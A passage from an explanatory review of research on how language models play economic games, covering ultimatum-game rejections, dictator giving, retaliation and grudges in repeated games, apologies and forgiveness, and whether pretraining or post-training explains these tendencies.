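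An overall rejection rate would not show these differences. People reject about 16 percent of offers in this game, according to the benchmark Bin Tareaf uses. A model could match that rate by refusing the lowest offers or by refusing one offer in six at random.

A second, more informative version of the experiment gave responders 40 points for rejecting an offer, instead of nothing. A payoff-maximizing player should then reject offers below 40 and accept offers above it, while a player with a memorised cutoff would keep using the same one.

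A fairness-minded player should also adjust. Accepting an offer of *s* points gives satisfaction *s* − *a*(100 − 2*s*), as in the ordinary game. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a responder who rejects is ahead by 40 points, and her satisfaction is 40 − 40*g*, where *g* is the weight on guilt. She rejects when

*s* < (100*a* + 40(1 − *g*)) / (1 + 2*a*)

With *a* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoff rises from 33 to 40. With both weights at 0.5, it rises from 25 to 35.

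Two models adjusted in a very similar way. Qwen2.5 7B raised its cutoff from 33 to 40, and Qwen3 14B raised its cutoff from 25 to 33. Bin Tareaf classes both as adjusting only partly to the new payoffs, but a responder who cared about both fairness and points would have adjusted by roughly these amounts. The match is not strong evidence of such a preference, because a formula with two adjustable weights can fit many pairs of numbers.

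Most of the other models can't be fairness-minded or payoff-maximizing in any ordinary sense. Qwen3 8B still accepted every offer, so it took 10 points when refusing paid 40. Two models lowered their cutoffs when refusing became more profitable. The largest model, Qwen3 32B, had no clear cutoff in the ordinary game but had one at 30 when refusals paid 40, so it lost 7 and 3 points by accepting offers of 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary, because about a third of the total is a familiar human cutoff. Only a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the group, set its cutoff where it would maximize its payoff.

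### What proposers expect

A model that expects responders to refuse unfair offers should offer more when it is the proposer, but it might also offer more out of generosity. Economists separate the two motives with the dictator game, in which the other player has to accept whatever the proposer gives. If a proposer gives 10 percent in the dictator game and offers 40 percent in the ultimatum game, it is presumably adding the extra 30 points to avoid a refusal.

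In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games. They copied the instructions and stakes from a 2011 study by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, in which people in villages in Northeast India divided between 20 and 20,000 rupees. They also added a stake of 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times per condition, giving only a number each time.

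Those instructions push proposers towards low offers by explaining that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount, so the smallest possible offer would earn the proposer the most. Human proposers who read this offered 19 percent on average, less than half the usual share. Most of the models offered more. GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 37 percent and GPT-4o 34 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 was close to the human average at 20 percent. Kimi K1.5 offered only 6 percent, DeepSeek-R1 4 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2 percent.

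Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave away as dictators: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and, at all but the highest stake, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five gave more as dictators, when the other player couldn't refuse. Sonnet 4.5 was one of them, so its 37 percent offer in the ultimatum game isn't a sign that it expected stingy offers to fail.

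DeepSeek-R1 best shows how a model might anticipate refusal, because it writes out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always gave nothing as a dictator. As a proposer, its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered more, and it wrote about how little it could offer without being turned down. In one example with 20 rupees at stake, it wrote, "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally", and added that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 percent. Its expectation of refusal here apparently came from published experiments on how responders behave, not from a dislike of low offers.

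All of these figures are harder to interpret because every prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. Polachek and colleagues also tried a version that repeated this request at the end. Seven of the models then offered more, including several that already offered more than people did. The repetition seems to have made them act out an idea of a generous human rather than behave more like real people.

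In Araujo and Uhlig's study, Llama 3.3 70B offered nearly all of the $10 when it played for itself against another AI. When it advised a human proposer, it recommended offering closer to 20 percent. In many of their rationales, the models treated rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for example, suggested keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance more likely. This makes little sense as a bargaining strategy, because even the most envious responder in Fehr and Schmidt's formula accepts half, so offering more doesn't improve the chance of acceptance. The same models also accepted much less than they offered. All six had average cutoffs below their own average offers, and Llama 3.3 70B would have accepted 10 percent.

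Some newer models also agree to even splits when told to be greedy. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned each model a greedy, fair or selfless outlook and had pairs of models bargain over $10 for up to five rounds. Their October 2026 revision added a check on four newer models, with ten games per condition. Greedy GPT-5.2 proposers kept 47 to 48 percent on average against greedy responders. Claude Opus 4.8 split the money evenly with fair and greedy responders but kept about 90 percent when the responder was selfless.

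Yadav and colleagues see the even splits as a failure to play the greedy role, and suspect that post-training makes the models too cooperative for it. But Opus 4.8 played the role quite well when the responder let it, keeping 90 percent. If it couldn't see the responder's instructions directly, the difference may have come from the responders, because the fair and greedy ones held out until they got half. A responder also loses much less by holding out in this version than in the one-shot game, because a refusal in the first four rounds only leads to another offer.

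GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the four, lost money by refusing offers. Even with a proposer instructed to be selfless, only 30 percent of its games ended in a deal in some conditions where the responder was fair or greedy. The three larger models reached a deal in at least 80 percent of games in nearly every condition.

### Imaginary money in a famous game

None of the models in these experiments could spend what they won, so their refusals weren't costly punishment in the full sense. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which tells the responder that the proposer has 100 tokens "which have real monetary value", but the model has no money to gain or lose. A villager who turns down a day's wages goes home without them, so her refusal shows how much she is willing to pay to avoid or punish a bad split. A model's refusal shows only how it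 responds to a description of that choice.

Researchers can still test whether the stated amounts affect the answer, as Bin Tareaf did by paying for refusals. If a model ignores the difference between 0 and 40 points, it is probably not weighing pride against earnings. A model that responds to the difference might treat real money the same way, particularly if a developer has trained it as an agent to protect a budget, but researchers can't infer that from the game alone.

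When a model replies with a single word, its choice may also depend on details unrelated to fairness. In a repeated cooperation game in the same benchmark, swapping the order of the two listed actions cut Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, though the rules and payoffs stayed the same. A test of whether models reject unfair offers should at least try both "accept or reject" and "reject or accept", describe the game in several ways, and check that the answers agree.

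The ultimatum game's fame is harder to control for. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on every offer below half of various totals, with several wordings, and found that inducing sadness or disgust made most of them refuse more often, as it does in people. The paper acknowledges that the models' training text may describe this result, since the game is so widely studied. Bin Tareaf asked models whether they recognised the games from their instructions, and their answers didn't predict how they played. This is some evidence against deliberate recall, but training could influence a model's choice even if the model can't name the game.

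Almost all of this evidence also comes from models already trained as assistants. Even text-davinci-002, the earliest one with a human-like refusal curve, had been through OpenAI's instruction training. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the tendency towards even splits comes from post-training or from the pretraining text, because they had no base models for comparison.

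## Do language models retaliate and hold grudges?

A responder in the ultimatum game reacts to one offer from a stranger, but retaliation needs a history, so researchers usually look for it in games that the same players repeat. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. In one version, both get 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 300 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns 100 points more in the current round whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect earn half as much as two who always cooperate.

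Suppose Ann and Bob have been cooperating, and Ann defects once by mistake. Bob might defect once in return and then cooperate again. If Ann doesn't retaliate, each of them earns 300 points over those two rounds instead of the 400 they would have earned by cooperating.

Bob might instead hold a grudge and keep defecting after Ann goes back to cooperating. Ann will probably give up and defect too, and from then on each loses 100 points per round. If every round has a 99 percent chance of leading to another, the game lasts 99 more rounds on average, and each loses almost 10,000 points in total. The threat of a grudge can deter Ann from defecting on purpose, but holding a grudge after a mistake only lowers both players' scores.

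In games with fines, Ann might also fine Bob back for punishing her, and people who expect such retaliation have less reason to enforce a norm.

*Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme case of unforgiving play. OpenAI's GPT-4 could cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but after the other player defected once, GPT-4 kept defecting. GPT-4 is an old model, released in 2023 and since replaced by many newer ones. The games were also short, lasting no more than about ten rounds.

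### Longer memories, less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran much longer games, of up to 500 rounds. They tested seven freely downloadable models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who claimed less gains 2 points and the player who claimed more loses 2. Claiming 5 counts as cooperating.

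All the players in a game were copies of the same model. Each prompt gave the chance of another round as 99 percent and the model's goal as maximizing its total payoff in the long run. The model then wrote out some reasoning and chose a move. The main variable was the number of past rounds shown in the prompt, which ranged from none to 80.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the model could see more past rounds. In the other ten, cooperation stayed above 90 percent whenever the model could see at least two past rounds. The table shows some examples.

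| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 98.7% | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 88.9% | 50.2% | 61.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 71.3% | 64.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 37.8% | 40.2% | 37.6% | 34.8% |
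| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some of the 18 declines are small, such as Mistral's in the trust game. But in 16 of the 18, cooperation fell by more than 10 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds, so the overall finding doesn't depend on the small declines.

Even a short memory can reduce cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B still cooperated 84.9 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see three past rounds, and most of its decline came as that history grew from three rounds to five. How forgiving a model is can also depend on the game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every history length above zero, but almost stopped cooperating in the trust game.

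Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to chance defections that stay in the prompt. Models choose their moves partly at random, so one eventually defects without provocation, and the other defects in reply. A prompt that displays only two rounds soon drops the incident, but one that displays 80 keeps it for 80 rounds, and each further defection adds to the evidence against cooperating. This would also explain why repeated runs of the same game diverged more at long history lengths, since the outcome depended on when the first few defections happened. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which a very long memory also reduced cooperation between people.

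To see which player causes cooperation to break down, the researchers paired an agent that could see two past rounds with one that could see 80. In the trust game, the long-memory agent cooperated less than its short-memory partner in all five models tested. With Llama 4 Scout, the long-memory agent cooperated in 4.2 percent of rounds and its partner in 32.3 percent. With Mistral 7B, the gap was only about 10 percentage points. Four of the five short-memory agents also cooperated less than they did with a partner whose memory was equally short.

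Liu and colleagues tested whether cooperation fell because a longer prompt makes a model reason worse, whatever the prompt contains. They kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, though it recovered less when more of the real record was left in place. The fall in cooperation therefore comes mainly from what the record contains, and length matters because a longer record has room for more defections.

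### Suspicion or a missing future

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what changes. Liu and colleagues counted words related to suspicion, such as "betray", "risk" and "retaliate", and words related to cooperation, such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive". As the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, the rate of suspicious words changed by at most 11 percent in all five models reported. Cooperative words became rarer in all five, and in GPT-OSS-20B they fell from about 36 to 15 per 1,000 words. So as cooperation collapsed, the models wrote less about what they could gain together, but mentioned betrayal about as often as before.

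A separate count compared words about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", with words about risks and past patterns. At 80 visible rounds, future-oriented words made up 50 percent of the total in the combinations where cooperation survived and 34 percent in the others.

These counts can't show that a loss of foresight causes defection. The decision to defect may instead cause the change in wording, since a model that is about to defect has less reason to write about mutual benefit. Word counts can also miss what a model is doing. By round 500 of one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning consisted of the previous line of the record, which showed all three players defecting, followed by its own decision to defect. That line contains no word from either list.

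Liu and colleagues therefore tried changing the reasoning directly. They trained Mistral 7B further on future-focused reasoning from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 percent. It also rose from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma, although the training included neither game.

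This is better evidence than the word counts, but 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. The games use different labels for the cooperative move, so it can't have learned only to repeat a label, but it could have learned to choose whichever option is nicer. It also played only against copies of itself, so we can't tell from these results whether it would still retaliate against a player determined to exploit it.

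Written reasoning sometimes reduces cooperation. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9 percent of the time when it reasoned first and always cooperated when it gave only its move. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed with or without reasoning, and Gemma 3 12B contributed in the public goods game about half the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't.

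### A grudge or a continued pattern?

Much of what Liu and colleagues observed in agents with long memories, which they call "grudge-holders", isn't a grudge. When two copies of the same model with the same long memory are both defecting, neither has a partner who has gone back to cooperating. In round 256 of one trust game, Gemma 3 12B noted that its opponent consistently defected and chose to keep defecting too. This was sensible, because cooperating against such an opponent earns 2 points and defecting earns 4. The games with unequal memories come closer to a grudge, because the short-memory agent kept trying to cooperate and the long-memory agent seldom reciprocated. However, the short-memory agent still defected in most rounds.

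A simpler explanation is that the model is continuing a pattern. After 80 lines of defection, the most likely next line is another defection, whether or not the model represents its partner as having wronged it. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that as defections fill the record, the model becomes more likely to produce more. Replacing the record with cooperative rounds would restore cooperation under either explanation, since it removes both the offences and the pattern.

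Editing only half of the record could help distinguish a grudge from a model copying its own past moves. Suppose the researchers changed the agent's past defections to cooperation but left its partner's in place. A model that was copying itself should then cooperate more, while a model with a grudge should not.

Chen (2026) ran a similar experiment on favoritism in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. She gave agents arbitrary group names, such as Blue and Gold, and a scripted record of ten rounds in which everyone had favored their own group. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider, and could keep some for itself. When the record showed only the agent's own past choices, 13 of 15 OpenAI models gave their own group at least 4.5 points more than the outsider. So a record of their own behavior was enough to make most models continue it. GPT-6 Astra,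 the newest of the 15, was an exception. It showed almost no favoritism after seeing only its own past choices, but gave its own group 5 points more than the outsider after seeing only other agents' choices.

This shows that a model's tendency to copy its own past choices can be strong enough to explain behavior that looks like loyalty or resentment, and that at least one recent model is influenced much more by what others did. But favoritism isn't retaliation, so the result doesn't settle what happened in the repeated games.

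### Punishing the punishers

When people play a public goods game, fines usually make them contribute more, but some players who are fined retaliate against high contributors. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, looked for the same behavior in six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Four agents played for ten rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every agent. In one version, agents could then pay 1 token to anonymously take 3 tokens from another player.

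In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the chance to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, contributions fell slightly at every size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Change in final contribution when agents can punish | Extra punishment per token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and given in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
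| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −2.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.51 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

The last column measures retaliation as the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. If agents retaliated after being fined, this correlation should be clearly positive, but it is close to zero at every size.

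However, these agents may not have known that anyone had punished them. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists each player's contribution in the current round, but not the fines the agent received earlier. An agent could at most infer a fine from lower earnings. An agent that didn't know it had been fined couldn't retaliate or learn to contribute more, which could explain both the near-zero correlations and the failure of punishment to raise contributions.

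The third column is also odd, because in three of the models, players who contributed more received *more* punishment. This resembles the human pattern of punishing generous players, which may be revenge for earlier fines. But the 1.5-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models did it even more strongly in the first round, before anyone could have been fined, so it can't have been revenge in that round. Only the largest model aimed its punishment at low contributors. Teo treats these results as provisional because they changed with the model's size and the wording of the prompt. Calling the fines "punishment", "deductions", "fees" or "points" affected contributions, but not in any consistent order.

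Teo also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions (instruction tuning is a form of post-training). In the game without punishment, the tuned models contributed more in the first round, the largest effect of any setting on first-round contributions. Teo suggests that instruction tuning gives models a general inclination to cooperate. The comparison covers only contributions, so base models might retaliate more or less than tuned ones.

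Players can also retaliate without fines by contributing less when others contribute less. People's contributions in this game fall by about 0.9 tokens per round, partly because many players match what others contribute and stop when others take advantage of them. The models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. When Teo asked the largest model how much it would contribute if the others gave various amounts, its answer rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token they gave, close to the human range. It could apparently work out a matching response when asked, but its contributions didn't decline over a real game as people's do.

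### Betrayal, apology and forgiveness

A more direct test of forgiveness is to make one player defect and then cooperate again. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran this test in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using two agents running on Google's Gemini. The agents played two firms that each choose how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the less each unit earns. Each firm makes 25 points per round if both produce 5 units, and about 28 if both cut back to 3.75.

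The agents had settled on an output of 3.75 when the researchers forced one of them to produce 5.625, the most profitable way to exploit a partner producing 3.75. The other agent retaliated once, raising its output to 5. The researchers then forced the offender down to 2.5, which they call an apology, and the other agent forgave it and returned to 3.75.

Some of this retaliation went beyond self-defense. Against an output of 5.625, the most profitable reply is about 4.7 units. Producing 5 instead lowers the victim's payoff by about 0.1 points and the offender's by about 1.8, so it counts as costly punishment, though the victim loses little. But the agents also started with an output of 5, and the victim may have just gone back to it. A sample prompt for the paper's other game also tells agents to punish anyone who exploits them. If the prompt in this game did the same, the agent was following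 an instruction. A single run can show that Gemini is able to retaliate and then forgive, but not how often it does so or whether it would do so without such an instruction.

Yao and colleagues also report that agents stopped punishing in the final round because punishment no longer had any future benefit. This suggests that the agents punished to deter, since a vengeful player would have no such reason to stop.

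People usually apologize in words, sometimes with compensation. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested both on four commercial models. Two copies of a model read a description of the result of a prisoner's dilemma round, and each decided whether to apologize. Each copy then saw the other's decision and message before making its next move. In a second experiment, an apologizing agent could also take over some of the other's penalty points. The table covers cases where one agent had defected against a cooperating partner and then apologized.

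| Model | Offender cooperates after apologizing | Victim cooperates after an apology | Victim cooperates after an apology with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 6 of 14 trials |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 29 trials |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 8 trials |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 1 of 30 trials |

Gemini's offenders almost always cooperated after apologizing, but more than half of its victims still defected. In the few trials with compensation, every victim cooperated. Claude's victims cooperated more often after an apology than without one (76 versus 46 percent), but compensation did not raise the rate further. Mistral's apologies meant little, since it apologized even when it was the victim. In the 30 trials where one copy had exploited the other and neither saw any earlier history, both apologized and then both defected.

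The agents chose whether to apologize or offer compensation, so these figures don't show what effect an apology has. GPT-5.5, for example, only once exploited its partner without offering compensation, so there is almost nothing to compare with. A victim may also defect for reasons other than anger. In one exchange, Claude explained that it had defected "to balance things out" after losing the previous round, as if the two players were taking turns. Because each trial ended after one more move, the experiment can detect a single act of retaliation but not a grudge.

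The best evidence of lasting grudges comes from Chen, who used the same group setting to study betrayal. After ten real rounds of sharing points, she added five scripted rounds in which two named members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. She then had the victim divide ten points between one of the offenders and an uninvolved member of the other group. With 14 of the 15 models, the victim gave the offender close to zero.

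The apparent anger also extended to members of the victims' own group who had taken no direct part. On 12 of the 15 models, victims gave these members much less and mostly kept the points for themselves instead of giving them to the other group. When Chen let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to leave their group, 92 to 100 percent of victims did so on 14 of the models, while on 13 models no agent did so if nothing had happened to it.

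In round 16 of some versions, the offenders apologized or returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. All three responses helped restore the victim's attachment to the group, and the reprimand worked best on 14 of 15 models. When victims on GPT-5.6 Terra divided ten points in round 30, they gave a member of their own group 2.3 points more than an outsider if nobody had tried to repair the damage. The gap was 6.1 points after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand.

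None of this helped the offenders themselves. In round 30, after 15 rounds without further mistreatment, victims running on the stronger models still gave the offenders about 0 of 10 points, even if the offenders had apologized or paid everything back. This fits the definition of a grudge better than any result from the repeated games. It is also hard to explain as copying a pattern of defection, because the victims treated the offenders differently from the rest of the group.

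This is still a mild form of grudge, because agents could withhold points but couldn't take any away. A victim that gave nothing to an offender could keep the points or give them to someone innocent, and a fairly forgiving person might do the same. To test whether these models are trying to hurt the offender, Chen would have to let victims give up some of their own points to reduce the offender's, with no benefit to anyone else.

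Chen had a group member cheat, without harming the agent in particular, and let the agent spend 1 point to disavow the cheater publicly. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 96 to 100 percent of agents spent the point. On some models, fewer did so when the rest of the group had already condemned the cheater. Among Anthropic's models, all agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 spent the point, compared with 12 percent on Sonnet 5.5 and none on Opus 5.5. The disavowal took no points from the cheater, so agents may have been protecting their own reputation as much as punishing anyone.

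## Does human text in pretraining cause these tendencies?

A chatbot that turns down an offer of 20 dollars out of 100 may have learned to do so from the quarrels and inheritance disputes in its pretraining text. It may instead be repeating a famous result, since economists have written about such refusals for more than forty years. Or the refusal may come mostly from post-training that rewarded the chatbot for standing up for fairness.

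More than one of these explanations could be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Test | Learned from human text in general | Recalled from published experiments | Taught in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model | Already refuses and retaliates | Does so in well-known games | Seldom does so |
| An unfamiliar game with the same choices | Behaves much as in the famous game | Loses the human pattern | Keeps whatever post-training taught |
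| The famous game with new payoffs | Adjusts roughly as people would | Keeps the published cutoff | No clear prediction |
| A model that read only text from before the first experiments | Still refuses | Has no result to repeat | Depends on its post-training |

### Base models as predictors of people

To separate pretraining from post-training, researchers can compare a base model with the assistant that a developer built from it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this for 120 pairs of models from 23 families. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that real people had made in four kinds of game:

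- In bargaining (1,788 decisions), two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value every round. If they never agreed, both got nothing.
- In negotiation (1,182), a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers, and either could leave to deal with someone else.
- In persuasion (3,180), a buyer decided in each of 20 rounds whether to believe a seller who profited from every sale, even of bad products.
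- In repeated matrix games (3,900), people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and everything that had happened before the person's choice, then read off the probabilities of the possible next words. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.3 and "reject" 0.6, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. The researchers correlated these predictions with what people did, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the possible decisions or both predicted people poorly.

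Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The first four rows of the table add up to that result, and the other rows show where the result reversed.

| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
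| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models predicted people better in the first round, before anyone had done anything to reward or punish. They also predicted people better in 2,416 one-shot games, with about 93,000 human decisions in total. From the second round on, base models predicted people better, winning 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

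Shapira and colleagues think that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards behavior that people approve of. This does little harm to accuracy in one-shot games, where people's choices are fairly close to the game-theoretic solution, the Nash equilibrium (a correlation of 0.62). Post-trained models' predictions were also closer to the equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for base models. In multi-round games, people bluff, hold out and retaliate, which the raters who guide post-training seldom reward. The reversal between one-shot and multi-round games also makes it unlikely that post-training simply damaged the models, since a damaged model should do worse in both.

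A base model's knowledge of how people respond to earlier offers comes from pretraining. Recall of published averages can't explain much of this knowledge, because nearly every decision followed a different history. The prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage either, since they still beat the post-trained models about five to one when both received plain text, and also when both received the chat format that only the post-trained models had learned. This is good evidence that models learn patterns in how people reciprocate and retaliate from pretraining.

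The study is weaker evidence about retaliation in particular, which wasn't scored separately. The history in the prompt includes the person's own earlier choices, and someone who has refused three offers will probably refuse a fourth. A base model could predict that by continuing the pattern, without connecting the refusals to an insult. Shapira and colleagues leave open which part of repeated play gives base models their advantage. The 235 comparisons are also not fully independent, since 97 of them come from Alibaba's Qwen models. The people were playing against language models, though in three of the four kinds of game nobody had told them so.

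A much broader study gives some reason to take the pattern explanation seriously. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in nearly every comparison, and in every area of psychology tested. The tasks included some with nobody to retaliate against, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. Base models therefore seem better at continuing records of human behavior in general, and bargaining may be just one case.

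The average differences in that study were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But they have grown from 0.02 for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 to 0.16 for those of Qwen3.5. If post-training were the main source of models' knowledge of people, the differences should be in the opposite direction. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) likewise found that general-purpose fine-tuning didn't improve predictions of human choices at any model size tested.

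### Predicting people without playing like them

A model can predict people's choices well and still behave quite differently from them. Suppose people reject offers of 20, 30 and 40 percent at rates of 70, 40 and 10 percent, and a model gives rejection probabilities of 35, 20 and 5 percent. The correlation is perfect, but the model would refuse only half as often as people do. Correlation measures only whether the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's rejection rates, so a model could win every comparison in the study by Shapira and colleagues and still accept low offers more often than people do.

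The standard prompt in that study also described the participant's role without asking the model to predict what a human would do, so a post-trained model may have answered with its own preferred move. When the researchers did ask for that prediction in the bargaining and negotiation games, base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons, so the post-trained models weren't doing worse merely because they had misunderstood the task.

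Whether a base model plays the way it predicts people would play depends on the prompt. When it continues a transcript of people playing, it plays roughly as they do. If the prompt is about an AI agent that manages a budget, the model plays a different character, and accurate predictions about human bargainers don't determine what that character will do.

### Recall of famous experiments

Models can remember published research. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 AI papers and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 against a summary of the real paper. The average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December, presumably because Opus 5's training data contained much less about the later papers. The ultimatum game has been famous for decades, so a large model very likely knows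 the usual results, but it's less clear whether that knowledge controls its choices.

One way to find out is to change a game so that the behaviour reported in published studies becomes a mistake. Bin Tareaf did this by paying responders to refuse, which exposed what looked like a memorised cutoff in Qwen3 32B. He also changed the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more points in every round, whatever the other player did. In the ordinary game, people often defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation left to lose. In the changed game, Qwen3 32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds, even though defecting could only lower its score. Three of the ten models tested defected at the end in this way. The most natural explanation is that they had learned a script for how such games end.

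Other famous results had little influence on the same small models. In the public goods game, people's contributions fall over time, but only one of eleven models contributed less by the end, while seven contributed more. The chance to punish raises people's contributions. It lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, even though agents paid to punish in 97 percent of runs for the median model. These failures count against the idea that the models repeat textbook results, and also against the idea that they absorb human behavior wholesale from their training text.

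Researchers can also keep the payoffs and disguise the game with a new story and new names for the moves. If a model refuses less often in the disguised version, the disguise may have prevented recall of the original experiment, or the new story may have led the model to play a more patient character. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that the framing of the instructions changed how often GPT-5.2 cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, with framing effects also present in Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. A single disguise therefore can't isolate recall. A better test would use many stories for each set of payoffs and name the original game in half of the prompts. If naming the game brings back the human pattern across all the stories, recall is probably responsible.

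Apparent recall can also come from the order in which options are listed. Bin Tareaf ran another well-known experiment, in which groups of 24 agents try to agree on a name from a list of ten. Several models immediately agreed on the first name on the list, and he at first thought they remembered the published result. But every agent had seen the list in the same order. When he shuffled it separately for each agent, five of these models still reached agreement, though they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50.

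### The same game in different languages

If models learn fairness from text, and norms differ between people who write in different languages, changing the language might change which offers the models refuse. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models played an ultimatum game that allowed counteroffers, 360 times in each language.

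| Language | Games ending in acceptance | Average first offer (of 100) | Responder's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 37.0 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 33.4 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 35.3 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and first offers were lowest in Punjabi. Despite the extra refusals, responders' payoffs did not differ significantly between languages. When the same models haggled over a price as buyer and seller, they reached agreement slightly more often in the Indian languages than in English, which rules out a general tendency to refuse in those languages.

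Every comparison with English in this experiment is flawed because the prompts for the other languages told the model to speak and bargain only in that language, while the English prompts had no such instruction. The instruction may have made the models haggle longer. It can't explain why Punjabi offers were also lower than Hindi and Gujarati ones, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test human players, so their results can't show whether Punjabi speakers make lower offers too. The differences between languages could reflect different norms or just the models' weaker skills in some of them.

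*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) has the same difficulty. It reports that cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English, based on six to ten runs for each of three models.

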